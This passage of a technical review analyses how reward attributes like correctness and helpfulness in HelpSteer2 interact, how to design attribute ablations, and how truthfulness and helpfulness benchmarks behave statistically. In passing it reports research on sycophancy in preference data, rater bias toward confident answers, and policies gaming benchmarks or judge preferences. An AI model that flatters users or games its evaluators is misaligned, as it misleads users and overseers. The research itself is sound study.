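Pooling many prompts could hide a conflict between two attributes within each prompt, but a correlation of 0.943 makes this unlikely. If differences between prompts account for half the variance in both scores and are perfectly correlated, the correlation within prompts must still be about 0.89, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.886 = 0.943. For it to be zero, differences between prompts would have to account for 94% of the variance. The pooled correlation of 0.50 for coherence is much less informative, because on the same assumptions it is compatible with no correlation within prompts.

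### Agreement between annotators

The agreement figures are quadratic weighted Cohen's kappas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weighting penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. The HelpSteer labels have no such figures because most of those answers had a single annotator.

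Agreement on HelpSteer2 was initially poor, at 0.47 for correctness and 0.17 for coherence. Wang and colleagues then clarified the guidelines, recruited up to five annotators per answer, kept the three annotations that agreed most, and excluded annotators who often disagreed with the rest. They also dropped prompts on which the helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than two points. These steps removed about half of all annotations. The final agreement figures therefore describe a selected set, and two annotators picked at random would agree less.

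A kappa of this kind is roughly the share of the variance that two annotators have in common, which would make more than half of the variance in one annotator's coherence scores noise. Averaging three annotators would reduce the noise to about 31% of the variance for coherence and 8% for correctness. Low agreement reduces an attribute's influence on the weighted sum, because a reward model trained with squared error learns the average score of similar answers, so its predictions vary less than the noisy labels do. Low agreement also makes the predictions less reliable, because with only about 20,000 answers the model will learn some of the noise.

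The same Llama 3 70B base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on HelpSteer, which has more answers. Cleaner labels probably explain part of this gap, but the prompts and answers also differed.

The agreement figures also suggest that the correlation of 0.943 partly reflects shared errors. By a rough calculation, even averages over three annotators could correlate at no more than about 0.92 if annotators' errors on correctness were independent of their errors on helpfulness. One annotator gives both scores, so if she overlooks a false claim, she will probably overrate the answer on both. The last filter considered only helpfulness, yet it raised agreement on correctness from 0.715 to 0.793, almost as much as it raised agreement on helpfulness. If both scores are wrong about the same answers, a separate correctness score is of little use for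 correcting the helpfulness score.

### The effective weights of the HelpSteer2 score

By the covariance rule, an attribute's influence on HelpSteer2's weighted sum depends not only on its weight but also on its spread and its correlations with the others. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the labels gives the following:

| Attribute | Weight | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the total |
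|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.83 | 39% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.02 | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.29 | 14% |

Coherence has 24% of the nominal weight but only 14% of the effective weight. Helpfulness and correctness make up the rest, and they are so strongly correlated that they act almost as one attribute.

The label statistics also give a rough estimate of what removing correctness from the reward would do. Wang and colleagues do not report the correlation between correctness and coherence, but if it is 0.5, as it is for helpfulness and coherence, correctness labels correlate at about 0.98 with the full score and about 0.92 with the score without its correctness term. Removing the term has a larger effect on the spread of the score, which falls from about 2.0 to 1.0. With an unchanged β, this has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. An experiment that removes correctness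 without rescaling the reward would therefore mostly test the effect of a weaker reward. Standardising the score, as Wang and colleagues did for PPO, avoids this problem.

For scoring on RewardBench itself, Wang and colleagues added two terms, with weights of 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Their effective weights are 0.38 and −0.30, so sophisticated language counted for more than coherence. A separate search for a larger reward model, with 340 billion parameters, gave weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.74 for correctness. The weight on helpfulness fell by more than half, probably in part because the two scores are so similar that one can replace the other with little loss of accuracy. These weights are therefore not a measure of how much each attribute matters.

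### What raters reward besides accuracy

All of this concerns correctness as annotators perceive it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how reliable that perception is. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, mostly from language models, for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Another group rated the same texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. In a regression of quality on the errors, refusal lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt had much smaller weights.

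This seems to contradict HelpSteer2, where correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Two design differences could explain the discrepancy. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups of annotators for errors and for quality, so one person's first impression could not influence both scores. They also counted refusals and irrelevant content separately from factual errors, while HelpSteer2's correctness score covers all three. If so, HelpSteer2's correlation is weaker evidence about factual accuracy than it appears.

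A policy trained on overall ratings that penalize refusal this heavily would gain by giving a doubtful answer instead of none. However, the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which seldom call for a refusal. The HelpSteer2 guidelines make at least one exception, for answers that decline for lack of internet access, which should score higher than answers that make up facts.

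Separate scores did not solve the problem either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the answers were irrelevant rather than less factual and the instructions asked for factuality in absolute terms. They also agreed less on factual errors (0.64) than on refusals (0.94), which are much easier to spot. These figures use a different agreement measure from HelpSteer2's.

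In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 examples for each error type and compared their results with the crowdworkers' marks. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity of language at 0.53. Adding annotators reduces random noise but not this kind of bias, because annotators who all trust a confident tone will agree on the same wrong labels.

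Human preference labels may also favor answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of human choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. All else equal, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

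Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 without training a policy on it. They used it to pick the best of several answers, then repeated this after adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. The answers picked with the added dialogue were more truthful. The reward model evidently had some information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

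Agreement is often appropriate, though, since many users are right. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Among HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer was preferred 59% of the time.

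The gap depended on the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters mostly favoured agreement where it was warranted, but in Chatbot Arena they favoured it most for invalid moral claims. These gaps are not adjusted for other features, as Sharma and colleagues' were, so the agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general human preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may still learn to reward agreement itself, and then reward agreement with false claims too.

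### Reward models and factual errors

Reward models have some of the same weaknesses. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six trained reward models on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers that includes pairs differing in factual correctness. The models chose the better answer in 73% to 83% of the normal pairs, but in only 20% to 35% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the models systematically scored the worse answer higher on the hard pairs. The paper attributes such failures to a bias towards long and detailed answers. ArmoRM, one of the six, combines scores for several attributes, and it chose the better answer in 34.6% of the hard pairs.

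Their alternative, RewardAgent, adds two automatic checks to ArmoRM's score, one for factuality and one for compliance with explicit instructions such as a length limit. The factuality check works in four steps. A language model lists the factual claims on which two answers differ, writes queries about them, gathers evidence, and scores each answer against that evidence. The evidence comes either from a search engine or from the model's own memory. For an ablation, Peng and colleagues replaced the four steps with a single score that the same language model gave directly:

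| Language model | Factuality check | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Four steps | 73.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Direct score | 54.0 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four steps | 66.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Direct score | 51.9 | 51.6 |

JudgeBench is a second benchmark of paired answers, restricted here to knowledge questions. With GPT-4o mini, the direct score reduced accuracy by 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench. With the weaker Llama model, JudgeBench results were close to chance either way, so the procedure only helps if the underlying model has enough knowledge. Surprisingly, using a search engine lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on JudgeBench from 68.2% to 60.7%, and Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results were the cause.

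This ablation changed both the attribute and the way of measuring it, because the direct score rates the whole answer. Much of the gain may come from making the model compare specific claims, which would fit the finding that people miss factual errors when they judge an answer as a whole.

### Interference inside a reward model

A reward model can also lose information when it has to learn two aims at once. The best evidence for this is on a different pair of attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, some on the helpfulness pairs, some on the harmlessness pairs and some on both. The models trained on both often did worse than the better of the two specialised models. Of the test items that at least one specialised model got right, they got only 57% right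 on average for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness.

For factuality questions this share was 40%, but that figure means little. The two kinds of specialised models answered only 28% and 33% of those questions correctly, and guessing among four answers would give 25%, so much of what the mixed models failed to retain was probably lucky guesses.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for a cause inside the networks. They identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data and found that nearly half were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from specialised models into a mixed one. Activations from the helpfulness model moved the mixed model's scores in the opposite direction to those from the harmlessness model. Merging two aims into one label can therefore create a conflict before policy training starts. Correctness and helpfulness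 should conflict much less, because their labels correlate strongly, but nobody has shown this with the same method.

### From labels to a trained policy

The correlation between labels on existing answers does not determine how a policy will raise its score. If a policy improved in the same way that more helpful HelpSteer2 answers differ from less helpful ones, its correctness would rise almost in step with its helpfulness. But it could also write more confidently or in more detail, and raters or a reward model might score that as both more helpful and more correct. The two scores would then stay highly correlated while actual accuracy fell.

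Gains in reward-model accuracy only partly carry over to the policy. Peng and colleagues used ArmoRM and the Llama version of RewardAgent to choose pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. They took the answers from either UltraFeedback or the model itself. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench measures helpfulness by having another model grade answers from 1 to 10.

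| Source of the answers | Pairs chosen by | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 39.5 | 54.8 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 45.0 | 52.5 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 44.1 | 55.1 | 5.8 |
| The model itself | ArmoRM | 44.4 | 51.6 | 6.0 |
| The model itself | RewardAgent | 48.5 | 55.3 | 6.1 |

RewardAgent was about 11 points more accurate than ArmoRM on RM-Bench, but when the training answers came from UltraFeedback, the policy trained with RewardAgent did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than the one trained with ArmoRM. When the answers came from the model itself, the RewardAgent policy did better on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Training with ArmoRM raised TruthfulQA scores but lowered TriviaQA scores, so the direction of its effect on factual accuracy depended on the test. RewardAgent's choices also reflected its check of whether answers followed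 instructions, so the gains cannot all be credited to factuality.

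## How an attribute ablation is designed and what the benchmarks can resolve

An ablation tests how a reward attribute affects a trained policy's behavior, which neither correlated labels nor a more accurate reward model can establish. An experimenter trains the same model with and without the attribute and compares the two policies. The comparison is informative only if the runs differ in nothing else and the benchmarks are precise enough to detect the difference in behavior.

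### Where to remove the attribute

An attribute can enter training at four points, and removing it at each of them tests a different claim.

| Place of removal | What the experimenter does | What a difference between the runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Stops asking annotators to score the attribute | Scoring it changes how they judge everything else |
| Reward-model target | Trains the reward model without this output | Learning to predict it improves the other predictions |
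| Scoring formula | Sets its weight to zero | Rewarding it changes the policy |
| Conditioning label | Deletes it from the SteerLM prompt | The model uses the label to tell kinds of answers apart |

Removing an attribute at annotation is expensive because it requires new labels. It could still affect the other scores, because one annotator usually gives all of them, and checking an answer's facts may change how that annotator rates its helpfulness. To test the reward-model target on its own, the experimenter has to use the same scoring formula, without the attribute, in both runs.

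Setting a weight to zero is the easiest option and the most direct test of what a reward for the attribute does. With PPO, it changes the reward of nearly every answer, but with DPO it matters only where it changes which answer of a pair counts as better. Suppose GPT-4 scores answer A 5, 2, 4 and 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and answer B 4, 5, 4 and 4. B has the higher average, 4.25 against 4.0. Without truthfulness, A leads 4.67 to 4.0, so the pair flips. The share of pairs that flip measures how much the ablation changed the training signal, and reporting it takes no extra work.

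For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues retrained the SteerLM model with one attribute missing from the conditioning labels in its prompts, so their results may not hold for PPO.

### What to keep the same

The two runs should use the same prompts, the same answers and the same earlier training. This is easy to get wrong when a method has several parts. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with four equally weighted rewards: for a correct answer, the required sections, references back to those sections, and a well-calibrated confidence score. Their baseline was rewarded only for correctness, but it had also learned from plain reasoning traces in the supervised stage, while the other models had learned from structured ones. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of both changes, as Sun and colleagues intended, and cannot isolate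 the effect of the three extra rewards.

Tuning one composition more than another can make it score higher even when it is no better. Suppose two compositions are equally good, and scores from repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the experimenter tries ten settings for the full composition, reports the best result, and runs the ablated composition once, the full composition will look about 1.5 points better on average. Each composition should get the same number of tuning trials, and the experimenter should select the best trial using questions that are not in the test.

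Reusing one setting for every composition is also risky. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced KnowRL, a method that rewards declining a question more than answering it wrongly. At the end of training, the model declined 0.2% of questions with the original paper's learning rate and 98% with a smaller adapter and the tenfold higher rate in the released code. An ablation at a single learning rate could compare a composition that trains stably with one that doesn't.

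Distance from the starting model is harder to keep equal. Dropping a term usually shrinks the spread of the reward and so acts like a higher β, as in the estimate for HelpSteer2. One remedy is to scale the remaining terms until the reward has its old standard deviation on a fixed set of answers. Another is to measure each policy's KL divergence from the starting model and compare checkpoints where the two values match. It is best to report results at equal β as well, because the extra distance may be part of the attribute's effect in practice.

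Rescaling also gives the remaining attributes more weight, so removing correctness also rewards helpfulness more strongly. To help separate the two effects, the experimenter could use a placebo term, keeping the correctness scores but shuffling them among the answers to each prompt. This preserves the number of terms and the spread of each score, and removes only the information about which answer earned which score. Because the shuffled scores add noise to training, this test would complement plain removal rather than replace it.

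Each composition also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Sun and colleagues report means and standard deviations over ten evaluation runs of one trained model, which do not show how much a second training run would differ. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and name this as a limitation.

### Which compositions to compare

With five attributes, a leave-one-out design takes six runs, one with all five attributes and five that each omit a different one. An add-one-in design also takes six, one with no attribute reward and five that each add a single attribute. A full factorial design tests every combination, which takes 32 runs.

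Leave-one-out ablation understates the effect of an attribute that another attribute duplicates. The invented truthfulness scores below illustrate this with two attributes. In the "duplicates" column, either attribute alone produces the whole gain, and in the "complements" column, neither works without the other.

| Reward includes | Duplicates | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Correctness only | 54 | 50 |
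| Helpfulness only | 54 | 50 |
| Both | 54 | 54 |

If the attributes are duplicates, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter in a leave-one-out study, while in an add-one-in study each appears to add 4 points. If they are complements, removing either one loses 4 points, but adding either one alone gains nothing. Only the factorial design distinguishes the two cases.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) has a real example, though it studies a different question. The paper trained a simple classifier to tell true from false answers by six superficial features, two of which concern negation. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715. Dropping the feature for answers that open with a negation lowered the AUC by 0.001, and dropping the count of negations lowered it by 0.074.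 Dropping both lowered it by 0.123, to 0.592. The opening-negation feature looks worthless when removed alone because the count already includes opening negations.

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so a leave-one-out study on those labels would probably find that correctness hardly matters, even if it does. One additional run that removes both attributes would show whether they substitute for each other.

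The factorial design also gives more precise estimates than leave-one-out from the same number of runs. It estimates an attribute's average effect by comparing the 16 runs that include it with the 16 that don't. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error from this variation is 0.35 points. With leave-one-out, the same 32 runs allow about five seeds per composition, and the standard error is 0.61 points. A well-chosen half of the combinations, 16 runs, is still enough to estimate every average effect and every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more attributes are negligible. The drawback is that developers usually want to know the effect of removing one attribute from a particular reward, which may differ from the average over all combinations.

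### Checks on the attribute, the length and the judge

A policy's answers may not get worse on an attribute when it is removed from the reward, so an experimenter needs a separate measure of that attribute. Wang and colleagues measured each HelpSteer attribute: helpfulness with MT-Bench, correctness with TruthfulQA, coherence by how predictable the text was to another language model, complexity with a school-grade readability formula, and verbosity by character count.

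A null result is hard to interpret without checking whether the reward term changed the attribute it targets. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FactGRPO, which rewards claims that evidence supports, once with a term for relevance to the question and once without. The two models got identical grades on 80% of TruthfulQA questions and 81% of SimpleQA questions, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the term had hardly made the answers more relevant. By their counts, about 10% of the supported claims in biographies were irrelevant in both runs, and on general instructions the share was 25% with the term and 26% without it. Because the term contributed only about 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3, and training lasted about a tenth as long as in the original method, the experiment provides little evidence about how rewarding relevance affects accuracy in general.

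Length needs its own control because raters tend to prefer longer answers and because long answers have more room for false claims. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison of six models, the model with the shortest answers (604 characters on average) had the lowest MT-Bench score, but the one with the longest (1,351 characters) came fifth, so length alone did not determine the ranking. If removing an attribute shortens the answers, some of the change in helpfulness may just reflect the change in length. At a minimum, a study should report the average answer length for every run. A better control is to compare answers of similar length, or to prompt every policy for the same length.

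The judge should also be independent of the reward. If GPT-4 scored the training answers and also grades the test, the policy can raise its test score by learning GPT-4's preferences, including its mistakes. This affects any study that trains on UltraFeedback and reports MT-Bench scores. A judge from another model family reduces the problem, but different models may still share a preference for confident or detailed prose. UltraFeedback's prompts also include TruthfulQA questions, so that benchmark isn't independent of the training data.

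### How the truthfulness benchmarks work

TruthfulQA is the usual test of truthfulness in this literature. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, for example what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them. Each question has sets of true and false reference answers. Researchers use three main scores:

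- **MC1** is the share of questions on which the model gives the single best answer a higher likelihood than any of the false ones.
- **MC2** adds up the likelihoods of all the true reference answers and divides by the total for true and false ones. The benchmark score is the average over questions.
- **Generation** scores are the shares of the model's own written answers that a judge marks as true, as informative, or as both.

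Suppose a question has two true reference answers, each with a relative likelihood of 3, and two false ones with relative likelihoods of 4 and 1. MC1 is 0 because a false answer is the likeliest. MC2 is 6/11, or 0.55, by the formula in *TruthFlow* (2025). But *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 as the share of questions on which the true answers together get more probability than the false ones, and by this definition the question scores 1. MC2 scores from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

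The multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, don't require the model to write anything, so they may not change if removing an attribute makes a policy abstain more often or add more false details to long answers.

Written answers show such changes, but the results then depend on the scoring rule. A model that always replies "No comment" scores 100% for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues also score informativeness. Their best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. The person they tested reached 94% and 87%. Some later work, such as *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), reports a combined score called True*Info. If a study computes this score by multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, the result can be far higher than the percentage that are both. For the GPT-3 model, 58% times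 63% would give about 37% instead of 21%, because many of its informative answers were false.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. A judge compares each answer with a reference and marks it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Amatya and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 600, its accuracy is 10% overall and 25% on attempted questions. If it then learns to decline 200 of the questions it used to get wrong, its overall accuracy stays at 10%, but its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 50%. The second accuracy figure reflects that the model has become more truthful, with no gain in knowledge. But that figure would also rise if the model answered only a few easy questions, so it should be reported with the abstention rate.

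For long answers, researchers split the text into claims and check each one. FActScore breaks biographies into statements with one piece of information each and reports factual precision. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify and, in Amatya and colleagues' setup, compares each with ten web search results. To keep very short answers from winning, they combine precision with a measure of detail. If S of an answer's T claims have support,

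P = S / T,  R = min(1, S / K),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for detail. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 24 has a precision of 0.50, and one with 4 out of 4 has 1.00. With K at 20, the longer answer nevertheless leads by 0.55 to 0.33. With K at 5, the shorter one leads by 0.89 to 0.67. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims among the models they compare, so adding a model to the study can change the scores of all the others.

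### How the helpfulness benchmarks work

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge model chooses between the tested model's answer and one from a reference model. The score is the share of instructions on which the tested model wins. A length-controlled version estimates what this share would be if both answers were equally long.

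An absolute grade allows comparison across studies in principle, provided the judge stays the same. A win rate depends on the reference model too.

### Known faults

TurnTrout (2025) argued in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, because the false options often paraphrase each other and the odd one out is usually right. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has only one true and one false answer. They think past results are probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the full list, which suggests that the extra options had not helped. This is weak evidence, since guessing alone gives 50% with two options and about 20% with five. A better argument is that the original MC1 and MC2 compute the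 likelihood of each answer separately, so the model never sees the other options and cannot look for the odd one out.

The new version has shortcuts too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it chose the true answer in 83% of the other half. Some of this accuracy probably comes from real knowledge, because anyone who knows medicine can reject "coughing can help stop a heart attack" without reading the question. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier can't use such knowledge because it sees only their six features, but it still got 68.9% right. According to the project page of *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

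This kind of shortcut is a particular problem for ablations, and it probably also affects MC1 and MC2 because they use reference answers from the same source. A reward that makes a policy more cautious, or more inclined to begin with "No", raises the likelihood of the true answers whether or not the policy has become more truthful. Removing an attribute that influences tone or length could likewise lower the score even if the policy is no less truthful. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance. On this set, 14 models rank in much the same order as on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915).

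Grading written answers against a reference avoids the shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues measured how well several methods agreed with the true verdicts on mathematics problems with known answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and a large model that judged answers without a reference scored 0.72. A small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 when it only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because most questions have one correct answer.

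Papers that use TruthfulQA have judged its answers in different ways. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to predict human verdicts on the answers, and it was right 90% to 96% of the time on models it had not seen. *TruthFlow* used GPT-4 and instructed it to rely on its own knowledge if an answer resembled none of the references. Amatya and colleagues used GPT-4o with SimpleQA's three grades, so a refusal no longer counts as a success. By their rule, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B is correct on 41.6% of the questions. Counting its refusals as truthful, as Lin and colleagues would, gives 52.4%.

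Scores depend on the judge even when the grading rule stays the same. Amatya and colleagues regraded the answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o, which changed up to a third of the labels. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, and one trained model's lead over it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3. They also reproduced FLAME, a method reported to improve factuality without reducing helpfulness, but the original AlpacaEval judge was no longer available. With a newer judge, the win rate was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Correcting for length raised it only to 38.6%, so length was not the main reason for the gap. The new judge may explain part of it, but so may the reward models, which Amatya and colleagues also had to replace.

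VeriScore's claim scores are unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the order of the models. For one model that gave mostly one-word answers, precision on general instructions was 0.10 if answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it tends to underestimate precision. It also credits true claims that do not answer the question.

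### What researchers use in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for TruthfulQA. *No One Size Fits All* (February 2026) reports MC1. The public leaderboard llm-stats listed TruthfulQA scores for 18 models in September, and Namjoo and colleagues' classifier, which never reads the questions, would have beaten 16 of them. In October, Amatya and colleagues used SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for short answers, with a judge grading what the model writes. For long answers, they used VeriScore on biographies and general instructions. The five methods they reproduced had no evaluation dataset in common. Recent work on factuality seems to be moving from multiple choice to written answers, but the older attribute ablations mostly report MC2 and MT-Bench, so both are still needed to interpret the evidence.

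### How small a difference the benchmarks can detect

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions on which their verdicts differ carry information. Score each question +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If a share d of the n questions change and the models are equally good, these scores have a mean of zero and a variance of d. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is therefore

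√(d / n)

With 817 questions and 15% of verdicts changing, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points. An observed difference must exceed about 2.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.8 points. That means 123 verdicts change, 77 for the better and 46 for the worse.

The share of 15% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. When Amatya and colleagues added the reinforcement learning stage of FactGRPO to its supervised stage, 38 TruthfulQA answers became correct and 42 ceased to be, which is 10% of the questions. Their runs with and without the relevance term differed in 20% of grades, though this includes changes between a wrong answer and a refusal. The detectable difference depends on this share and on the number of questions:

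| Share of verdicts that change | Detectable difference, 817 questions | Detectable difference, 476 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 15% | 3.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 4.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 30% | 5.4 points | 7.0 points |

The cleaned version of TruthfulQA is less biased but also less able to detect small differences. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of questions, detecting a true difference of 2 points would need about 2,900 questions, and 1 point would need nearly 12,000. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* has the results of 150 models on each of the 817 questions, which can be used to estimate that share more accurately for MC1.

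These figures are for one pair of trained models and exclude variation between training runs. If a composition's true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the detectable difference with one run per composition rises from 3.8 to 5.5 points. With three seeds per composition, it is about 4.4 points. Testing five attributes at once also requires a stricter threshold, such as a 1% level for each test, which raises the detectable difference from 3.8 to 4.6 points without accounting for seed variation.

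MC2 may resolve smaller differences because it averages probabilities, which can all shift slightly. If the change per question has a standard deviation of 0.15, a true difference of 1.5 points is detectable. Readers cannot calculate this standard deviation from studies that publish only the average. A small uniform shift in probabilities also may not change any written answers.

SimpleQA has a different limitation for small models. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B answered only 34 of 1,000 questions correctly, so even a large relative loss of knowledge would lower its score by one or two percentage points.

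Suppose the difference between two models' grades on the same MT-Bench question has a standard deviation of 2. The detectable difference in average grade is then 0.44 if all 160 answers are independent, and 0.63 if a question and its follow-up count as one observation. On AlpacaEval, a policy compared directly with its ablated version would need a win rate of about 55% to show reliably that the two differ. Small human evaluations are even less precise. Wang and colleagues had three volunteers rank the answers to each of 80 prompts, and SteerLM beat Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons. That is 2.3 standard errors above 50% if the 240 judgements are independent, but only 1.3 if the three volunteers' judgements of a prompt count as one.

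### A specification for a credible study

A study of five attributes with the following features could support a claim about one of them:

1. It states where it removes the attribute and, for DPO, how many training pairs flip.
2. It trains at least seven compositions: the full one, five with one attribute missing, and one without the two most correlated attributes. With three seeds each, this takes 21 runs.
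3. Every composition gets the same data, the same earlier training and the same number of tuning trials. The study reports each policy's KL divergence from the starting model and compares the policies both at equal β and at equal divergence.
4. A measurement that played no part in the reward confirms that the removed attribute fell.
5. Truthfulness scores come from written answers, with correct, false and declined answers counted separately. About 3,000 questions are enough to detect a difference of 2 points between two trained models, if seeds vary little.
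6. The helpfulness judge comes from a different model family than the annotator, its exact version is on record, and the study reports answer lengths and a length-controlled score.
7. The researchers state the smallest effect they could detect before they run the tests, correct for the number of attributes, and publish the verdict on every question.

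## Experiments that remove one attribute at a time

In 2023, Wang and colleagues removed HelpSteer's five attributes one at a time and measured truthfulness and helpfulness each time. The differences were small, and most could be noise. Two experiments with reinforcement learning found much larger effects, though on narrower tasks.

### HelpSteer

The HelpSteer experiment used SteerLM, which puts attribute scores in the prompt as labels instead of using them as rewards. Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 13B to score answers on nine attributes. Five came from HelpSteer, and the other four (quality, creativity, humor and toxicity) came from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations by volunteers. They used this model to label the Open Assistant conversations, then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on them for 800 steps with the labels in the prompt. In testing, they requested a score of 0 for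 creativity, humor and toxicity and 4 for the other six attributes.

For each ablation, Wang and colleagues left out one label and fine-tuned the 70B model again. In the published paper, they describe leaving the label out during both training and use, but in the preprint they mention only training. The model learned from the same Open Assistant answers every time, so removing a label changed only the information attached to each answer.

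| Labels removed | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA MC2 | Perplexity | Grade level | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.5613 | 2.876 | 8.658 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.5754 | 3.066 | 8.571 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.5474 | 3.014 | 8.991 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.5381 | 2.973 | 8.265 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.5374 | 2.872 | 8.019 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.5217 | 3.718 | 8.333 | 1,022 |
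| All five HelpSteer labels | 6.90 | 0.5393 | 6.138 | 7.945 | 825 |
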